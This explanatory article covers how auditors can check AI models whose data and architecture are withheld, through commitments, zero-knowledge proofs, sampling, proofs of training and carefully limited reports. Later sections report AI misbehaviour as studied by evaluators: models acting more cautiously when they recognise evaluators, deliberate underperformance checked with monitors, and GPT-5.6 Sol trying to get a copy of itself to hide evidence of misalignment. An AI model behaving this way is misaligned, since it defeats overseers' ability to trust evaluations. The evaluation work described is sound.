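These controls mainly protect the developer from the auditor, but they can also help a dishonest developer. A developer that reads the session logs during the audit can see which records the auditor is checking and alter the others. The auditor can ask for an independent party to hold the logs until the work is finished. The developer should also give the auditor a hash of every file before the first visit. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character.

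### Sending a program to the data

If the records are too sensitive for the auditor to read, the auditor can write a program for the developer to run on them. The auditor then receives only the agreed results. A hospital's auditor could count the patients over 85 in the training data or search it for published exam questions. The bank's auditor could refit the credit score, since fitting three weights to 200,000 records takes seconds.

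If refitting gives 0.8, 2.0 and −0.1, the file is consistent with the bank's statement. But many sets of records produce the same three weights, so a bank that wanted to hide that a region was missing could adjust the remaining records until refitting gave those weights.

Counts alone can reveal something about individuals. If the file contains 41 patients over 85, and 40 after the program excludes one village, exactly one patient over 85 lives in that village. The developer can refuse to release small counts or add random noise to them, which makes the results less accurate.

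Hardware attestation helps when the auditor doubts that the developer ran the program unchanged. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer received. If the program also outputs a fingerprint of its input file, the auditor can tell whether two results came from the same records.

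Attested programs run at close to normal speed, so attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that it depends on trusting the hardware. This is a serious weakness in an audit because the developer often owns the machine, and researchers have broken such protections on hardware they could physically tamper with. A machine owned by a cloud company with no stake in the result would be safer.

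### How a lender can prove its model's accuracy

A lender can prove, for example, that its secret model is wrong about at most 10% of applicants without showing the model to anyone. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tools this requires, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

1. The lender joins the model's weights $h$ to a long random number $\rho$, computes a fingerprint of the two together, and gives it to the auditor. This is the commitment, $\text{com}=\text{Commit}(h;\rho)$.
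2. The auditor sends the lender a set of applicants whose outcomes are known.
3. The lender runs the model on them and computes a proof that it knows weights and a random number that match the commitment, and that the model with those weights is wrong about at most 10% of these applicants.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

The commitment is binding, meaning the lender can't feasibly find a second model that matches it, and hiding, meaning the auditor can't work out the model from it. Hiding requires the random number. If the three weights of the credit score have one decimal place each and lie between −5 and 5, there are only about a million combinations, and the auditor could try them all in seconds if the commitment didn't include the random number.

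A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement is true but reveals nothing else about the secret. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the lender's calculation, because random checks can verify it with much less work. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the lender claims that $AB=C$, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Calculating the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The auditor can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, $r$, and check whether

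$$A(Br)=Cr$$

This check takes three million multiplications and almost certainly detects even one wrong entry in $C$. Proof systems combine many similar checks, and a zero-knowledge system also masks the values so that the auditor never sees the weights.

After the audit, the lender can use the same commitment to prove to a customer that a decision came from the audited model. This proof is much stronger evidence than a statistical test for a swapped model.

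The auditor's software has to know what kind of calculation it is checking, so the lender normally discloses the architecture and hides only the weights. If the lender proves that the committed model is a single income cutoff, the auditor no longer has to rely on the lender's claim, and eight queries are again enough to determine the decisions for 200 applicants.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs for large language models now require much less computation than before, but the systems prove different things. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others from Solberg.

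| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

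Sable runs on one graphics processor, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices. An accuracy audit with 10,000 cases of that length would cost about $640 and take 11 days on one processor. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for the bank's three-coefficient formula, which needs only a few multiplications per applicant.

Solberg warns that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs like Sable's. In its current form, the system suits open-weight models, for example when a customer wants to know whether a host is running the model it advertises.

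The proof also applies only to a version of the model that has been converted to whole numbers. Sable converts it because floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. On one standard text, the converted 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to the answers customers get only if the host serves them the converted version.

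According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and the system doesn't check the random choice of words. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services in which a published commitment fixes the weights before any proof. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

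*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a faster check. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. But the auditor sees some of the weights, and a single path provides no direct evidence about the rest of the network.

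### Fixing the model before drawing the data

An accuracy proof covers only the applicants in the audit. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues reported that a certified model could score over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same population. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, even though the cryptography in those schemes works as intended.

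The remedy is for the lender to commit to its model before it sees any of the audit data. The auditor then draws applicants at random from the population of interest, independently of the model and its training data, and the lender produces the proof. The auditor therefore can't use public test sets or records that the lender saw in an earlier audit.

Luck and colleagues also calculate what a pass means. Let $t$ be the error rate that the lender claims, $\delta$ a margin for chance, and $n$ the number of applicants. The model passes if its error rate in the audit is at most $t+\delta$, and the auditor then concludes that its true error rate is at most $t+2\delta$. The probability of wrongly failing a model that meets the claim, or of wrongly passing one whose true error is above $t+2\delta$, is in each case at most

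$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

If the lender claims an error rate of 10% and the auditor tests the model on 10,000 applicants with a margin of 2 points, the model passes if its measured error rate is at most 12%. The auditor can then report that the true rate is at most 14%, with less than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes 40,000 applicants.

Fresh data are hard to get in lending because nobody knows yet whether today's applicants will repay. The lender could commit to its model now, and the auditor could test it a year later on loans made after the commitment. The result would still describe only the applicants who got loans.

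### Checking a sample of the developer's work

Judging a model's answers can cost more than running the model, for instance if a doctor has to read each one. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to the developer without having to trust the developer.

Suppose the developer of a hospital chatbot claims that 5% of its answers are harmful. The auditor collects 10,000 fresh questions from patients. The developer runs the chatbot on all of them, has its doctors judge the answers, and sends the auditor every verdict. The auditor confirms that 5% of the verdicts are "harmful", then picks 150 answers at random for its own doctors to judge. If 7% of the answers are really harmful, at least 2 in every 100 verdicts are wrong, and the chance that 150 random checks miss all of them is about 5%.

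In general, if $g$ is the smallest discrepancy the auditor wants to detect, the developer evaluates on the order of $1/g^2$ answers and the auditor only about $1/g$. Detecting a discrepancy half as large requires the developer to evaluate four times as many answers, but the auditor only twice as many. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor can't succeed with substantially fewer evaluations. The same approach works for accuracy and several measures of fairness.

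Two honest teams of doctors will sometimes disagree, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that the developer lied. Couteau and colleagues give a version that allows for this if $g$ is more than twice the average disagreement. If the teams disagree about one answer in 100, the auditor can detect only discrepancies of more than 2 points.

The auditor still has to collect all the questions, on the order of $1/g^2$ of them, and the researchers prove that no exchange with the developer can reduce this number in general. The auditor could avoid collecting questions by having a computer generate them. If a lottery draw determines which questions are generated, and is held after the developer has fixed the model, the developer can evaluate one set for any number of auditors. The result then applies to real patients only if the generated questions resemble theirs, which the method doesn't check. Generated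 records did very badly in the simulated fairness audits described earlier.

The method also assumes that the model stays fixed during the audit. A commitment could enforce this, but Couteau and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

### Proofs of training

An accuracy proof doesn't show what data the developer trained the model on. To let an auditor check this, the developer can save the order in which it used the data, every random choice made during training, and copies of the weights at regular intervals, and commit to this record. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the recorded training steps from the saved weights at the start of each one, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

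Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly used other data in 50 of them. An auditor who re-runs 60 intervals, using 6% of the original training compute, has about a 4% chance of missing all 50. But if the developer used other data in only one interval, the chance of missing it is 94%, and a small amount of data may be enough to give a model a hidden fault.

An auditor who re-runs training also has to allow for rounding. Even if the developer is honest, two runs on different chips drift apart slightly, so the auditor has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within that tolerance. Re-running short intervals limits the drift because each re-run starts from saved weights. The developer can also use exact arithmetic or record how it rounded. Either method removes most of the need for a tolerance but slows down training or takes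 more storage. Storage needs are already large, since 1,000 copies of a model with 7 billion weights fill 14 terabytes.

A developer might also invent a plausible record after training ends. This is harder if it has to publish a commitment to each saved copy of the model as training proceeds, and if a public random number determines the order of the data. The auditor should also check that the first weights are random numbers generated from a known seed. If they aren't, the developer may have started from another company's finished model, whose training the record doesn't cover.

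An auditor needs the training data and suitable hardware to re-run any of the training. A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the data secret, but such proofs are still too slow for a whole large model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof for one 512-token challenge took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, counting only the operations that the system covers. A trillion tokens of training text contain almost 2 billion passages of that length, so these proofs are practical only as spot checks.

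*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) aims to certify that a model generalises without proving the whole training run or showing the auditor the training data. A model generalises if it does about as well on new cases as on its training data. The method adjusts the finished model's weights in a few small steps, each based on a small random batch of training data, and measures how sensitive the model's errors are to these changes. If this sensitivity fluctuates a lot from step to step, the model probably generalises badly. Across 1,152 image models, the measure had a rank correlation of up to 0.90 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with about 0.6 for older measures.

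They estimate that a zero-knowledge proof of this measure would take 24 to 89 minutes for three small image networks, while proving the networks' whole training would take 26,016 to 118,671 hours, or up to 13.5 years. They extrapolated these times from another system's results. The proof would establish only the value of the measure, not that the model generalises. It also assumes that the committed dataset is authentic. Because the method uses only training data, it can't show how a hospital's model would treat a group of patients missing from those data.

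### Whether the data were suitable

A developer can prove which data it used without proving that the data were suitable. Suppose the bank proves that it fitted the credit score to the 200,000 records behind a commitment. The proof would still be valid if those records left out an entire region, or if the bank counted people as defaulting after one late payment.

Luck and colleagues point out that in an existing proof of training, the developer chooses the data and so could invent or duplicate records. They suggest that each person in a dataset sign their own record with a digital key. The developer would then prove that every record carries a valid signature from a different person, which would make faking records much harder. They leave an efficient version to future work. Signatures also wouldn't stop the developer from leaving people out. To check for omissions, the auditor needs data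 from another source, such as a bank's ledger or a regulator's count of loans by region.

For a language model, the developer could prove that no document in a committed dataset contains the exact text of a published exam question. The proof wouldn't rule out reworded copies.

Whether the data are suitable depends on what the client wants to use the model for. A developer could prove that 40 of its 50,000 patient records belong to people over 85 without revealing any of the records. No proof can establish whether 40 is enough, but the auditor would know to test the model on that age group.

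## What the audit report can claim

An auditor who tests a model properly can still mislead readers by claiming more than the tests support. Suppose the auditor finds only a small gap between men's and women's approval rates and writes that a bank's credit score is "fair". Readers may take this to cover every group, every branch and next year's version of the score.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a 2025 guide for policymakers, recommends checking what the claim is, what its author tested, and why the test supports the claim. When a developer withholds facts, the auditor also has to check which of those facts the claim depends on.

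### What each kind of claim requires

| Claim | What the auditor has to know | What the auditor can report without the training data and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour on a stated population | The model's genuine answers for a random sample of that population, and which version gave them | A rate or a gap, with its interval |
| Absence of a rare failure | For "rare", the answers to many independent cases like those in real use; for "never", the form of the model or a proof that covers every case | An upper limit on how often the failure happens in ordinary use |
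| Cause of a failure | The inputs, how they combine, the software around the model, and often the training records | When the failure happens, and which explanations remain possible |
| Behaviour on a new population | Cases and outcomes from that population | Nothing, until someone tests a sample of it |
| Lawful use of data | The source of every dataset, the licences or consents, and the law that applies | At most, that the model probably trained on a particular text or a close copy |

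Auditors are most tempted to overclaim when explaining what causes a model's errors. Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends wrong doses for children. By changing only the patient's age in the question, the auditor can show that the errors begin below the age of 12. The cause could be a lack of children in the training data or a hidden instruction to assume an adult patient, and the auditor can't tell which from this test. The developer would fix the first by collecting more data and the second by deleting a sentence, so a wrong guess in the report could waste months.

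Even with full disclosure, an auditor could only predict how the model would perform on new populations, and someone would still have to test that prediction. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, made a similar point about advanced models in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

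One unlicensed book may be enough to show that a developer used data unlawfully, but clearing the developer requires knowing about every source. An auditor with strong evidence that the model trained on a book still doesn't know whether the developer had a licence for it, so the report should give the evidence and leave the legal conclusion to someone who has seen the contracts.

### One finding, written twice

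Suppose an invented lender, Northgate, lets an auditor submit applications to its credit score but discloses neither the inputs nor the training data. Its contract with the client allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates. A weak version of the finding might read:

> We audited Northgate's credit score and found that it treats women fairly. The score does not use gender, and Northgate built it from representative, nationwide data.

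The same work supports this version:

> In May 2026 we submitted 10,000 applications to version 4.2 of Northgate's credit score through a test interface that showed us only approvals and refusals. We had drawn 5,000 men and 5,000 women at random from everyone who applied between January and April 2026. The score approved 62.0% of the men and 59.0% of the women, a gap of 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9), which is within the contract's limit of 5. Northgate told us that its branches use the same version as the test interface, that the score does not use gender, and that the training data cover every region. We did not verify these statements. Our result applies to real customers only if the first is true, but it does not depend on the other two. Northgate declined to show us the list of inputs or the training records, citing trade secrets, so we draw no conclusion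 about what causes the gap or about applicants unlike those in our sample. This finding expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if Northgate changes the score, its inputs or the approval cutoff, or begins lending to a new type of customer.

The weak version gives no measure of fairness, so nobody could prove it wrong. It also presents two of Northgate's own statements as the auditor's findings. The longer version sorts the unverified statements by whether the result depends on them, which shows the reader where more checking would be worth the money. Here the auditor should try to check the first statement, perhaps by comparing the test answers with the letters that real applicants received.

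Few readers will read four paragraphs, so the report needs a summary that includes the limits of the findings: "Version 4.2 approved women slightly less often than men in early 2026, within the contract's limit. We don't know why." A press officer can still quote only half of this summary, but can't quote it as calling the model fair.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar contents for reports on audits of the most advanced AI companies. The report should state its scope, including anything the auditor left out and whether that was because access was refused. It should also give the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, also treats readers' ability to judge the limits of an evaluation as essential.

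Brundage and colleagues want every certification to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire or be downgraded when any of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change in an AI system. If the auditor and developer agree on one before testing, they avoid arguing about it afterwards, when one side has a good result to protect.

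The developer should be able to correct factual errors in a draft. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the developer's comments on record and including them in the final report where appropriate, so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditor responded. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

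Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels don't grade safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical access, on top of the level before | What readers can rely on | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; written statements about training | The auditor found no glaring problems in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
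| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access; samples of training logs and parts of the training data; interviews across departments | Direct evidence supports most conclusions, and the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models; the training data; records of computing use; authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
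| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, tamper-evident records; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimated, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

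At the recommended baseline, the auditor gets the developer's unverified account of training but none of the training data. An AAL-1 report can support the first row of the table of claims and an upper limit for the second. It can't support much about causes or whether the data was used lawfully, so its readers need the same caveats as Northgate's readers.

The levels also cover whole companies, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the auditor may examine the public chatbot while the company's staff use a riskier internal version. Or every component may pass its own test, but the combination may be unsafe once the model can use other software.

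One weakness of the scheme is that it puts several kinds of access on a single scale. An auditor of an open-weight model has all the weights, which is more than AAL-2 requires, but may have no access to the training data or to interviews. No level describes that combination. The levels also fit small models poorly, since reading a three-coefficient formula takes only minutes. The level is a useful summary, but the report still has to list what the auditor saw.

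Other criticisms concern audits of advanced AI in general. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo considers a million documents as useless as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. The AALs partly meet this objection, since even AAL-1 includes interviews with key staff. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would be hard to afford at AAL-1 prices.

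Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees is a recipe for "cultural capture". If she is right, the danger is greater at higher assurance levels, because AAL-3 keeps the lead auditor at one company for years. Brundage and colleagues' safeguards at that level include several auditors, payment from a source other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. These would do more to reduce financial pressure on auditors than to limit the influence of friendships with employees.

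More access may not help if the model recognises the auditor. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks and varied only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor can reduce this problem by studying real conversations, although Steinhardt points out that a random sample won't reveal new problems before they happen.

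Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that evaluations, which the scheme relies on, become less accurate as they broaden from a single model to systems of several interacting agents. Other co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out evaluations and could gain from a rule that requires them. That interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to get the cost estimates from someone else as well.

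### What METR took on trust

METR, an experienced evaluator, had to deal with missing facts in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It assessed whether this model, or others OpenAI might develop over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or operate on their own while evading shutdown. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes, with an interval for that task length of 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5.

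That conclusion also depended on facts about training that METR couldn't observe. It sent OpenAI a checklist and published a summary of the answers, including these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the abilities in question.
- Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve the model's performance.

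METR stated that it had not verified these answers and had assumed they were true. Its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 had also relied on OpenAI's assertions about subjects such as the model's expected capabilities and the pressures in its training.

METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning and found no signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. An automated monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test flagged seven transcripts, but all were false alarms. However, this check works only if the model writes down what it is really considering, and METR's evidence for that included OpenAI's statement about training. If the statement was false, the transcripts are also much weaker evidence. An auditor should say when a check depends on a developer's statement, because readers who see the two side by side will probably count them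 as independent evidence.

METR had another reason to doubt that the model was deceiving it: the model seemed too unreliable to do so without leaving traces. This argument was reasonable in 2025, but it weakens as models become more capable.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation report. METR says that the staff were checking for confidential information and that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public facts, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Any report that a developer has the right to approve should include the same warning.

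By June 2026 METR could no longer settle the question about hidden reasoning in the same way. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) observed the model reasoning about its test environment, and worried that further training might only teach models to evade monitoring better. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

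With the access it had in 2025, METR could measure what the model did on its tasks and reach a conclusion about risk that held if OpenAI's answers were true. In 2026 it identified a question that this kind of access could not answer. An auditor with training logs and earlier versions of the model could investigate that question, for example by checking whether OpenAI had penalised visible bad reasoning and whether the behaviour itself had become less common or was only mentioned less often.

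### The buyer's position

A bank that uses a purchased credit score to make loans remains responsible for those loans. US bank regulators issued guidance on how to handle this in 2011 (SR 11-7), and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority did so in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Regulators revise such documents, so the auditor should cite the version in force on the date of the report.

Under SR 11-7, a bank holds a vendor's model to the same principles as its own. It asks the vendor for evidence about the design, test results and known limitations, and checks whether the development data are representative of its own customers. The vendor may withhold code and implementation details, but the bank still has to validate the model. It then relies more on sensitivity analysis (changing inputs to see how the score responds) and on comparison with other models. It also monitors the model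 against its own outcomes and plans for what to do if the vendor stops supporting it. Under SS1/23, a bank should similarly check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor the model's performance using its own results.

The bank should set an alarm level for monitoring in advance. If 4% of borrowers normally default and the bank makes 2,000 loans a month, the monthly default rate will exceed 4.9% by chance about once in 50 months, so a rate above that is worth investigating. But defaults take time to appear, and applicants who were refused loans can't default. The bank should therefore also watch for early signs, such as missed first payments, and for changes in who applies.

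Where an audit leaves a question unanswered, the buyer can limit how the model is used. Northgate's client could use the score only for applicants like those in the sample and send everyone else to a loan officer. A hospital could stop a chatbot from answering questions about children until it has tested the chatbot on such questions. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. A buyer can make a finding affect decisions by writing its limits and expiry date into the contract.

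The buyer should sometimes refuse the model. US law entitles people who are denied credit to specific reasons, so a lender shouldn't use a secret score to deny credit if it can't get accurate reasons from it. A hospital should also refuse if a failure would do irreversible harm before monitoring could detect it. For example, a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed may die before the monthly figures arrive. The exception is when the vendor agrees to a trial on past records or a silent run in which doctors don't see the output.

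### Who should bear the burden of missing facts

One view is that undisclosed data and architecture should count against the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite two standards for financial auditors, the international ISA 705 and the American AS 3105.

Those standards are milder than "adverse inference" suggests. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for the missing part, or declines to give an opinion. The auditor gives an adverse opinion when there is evidence that the accounts are materially wrong. So the precedent mostly supports the other view, that missing facts should only narrow the finding.

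How much an auditor can infer from a refusal depends on what the auditor offered. Suppose half of all lenders have a serious gap in their training data. Of those with a gap, 80% refuse to show their records, and of those without one, 60% refuse to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of a gap only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose the auditor offers to read the records at the lender's office and take nothing away. If only 10% of lenders without a gap still refuse, but 80% of those with one do, a refusal raises the chance to 89%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the auditor should offer a way around the stated objection before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

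However, if missing facts only narrow the finding, a company can benefit from withholding them. Suppose one lender opens its records and the auditor reports that only 2% of the loans came from rural areas. A second lender refuses to open its records, so its report contains no such criticism and looks better. The auditor can prevent this by listing withheld facts as prominently as faults, along with the question each one leaves open.

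The two views are easier to reconcile if the audit's finding is separate from the decision to buy or license the model. The finding should stay narrow, as in "we could not determine whether the score disadvantages rural applicants," because the stronger claim that it does may be false. In the decision, the missing fact should count against the developer, who can usually supply it most easily and who profits from the sale. The applicants would be harmed by a mistake and had no say in what the developer kept secret. This applies even if the developer doesn't know what is in its data and has not obstructed the audit, because the buyer's risk is the same.

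A strict burden of proof favours large companies, because a small developer may not be able to afford a $300,000 audit. Buyers can allow for this by asking for more facts when the possible harm is greater. A small lender can provide a list of inputs and a count of training records by region at very little cost.

Disclosure alone also shouldn't earn a good finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and discusses how to ensure that the access AI companies have promised produces useful results. "Northgate gave us full access to its training records" shows only that Northgate cooperated. "We compared 300 randomly chosen records with the original loan agreements, and all 300 matched" is evidence that the records are real, though it doesn't show that Northgate used them to build the score.
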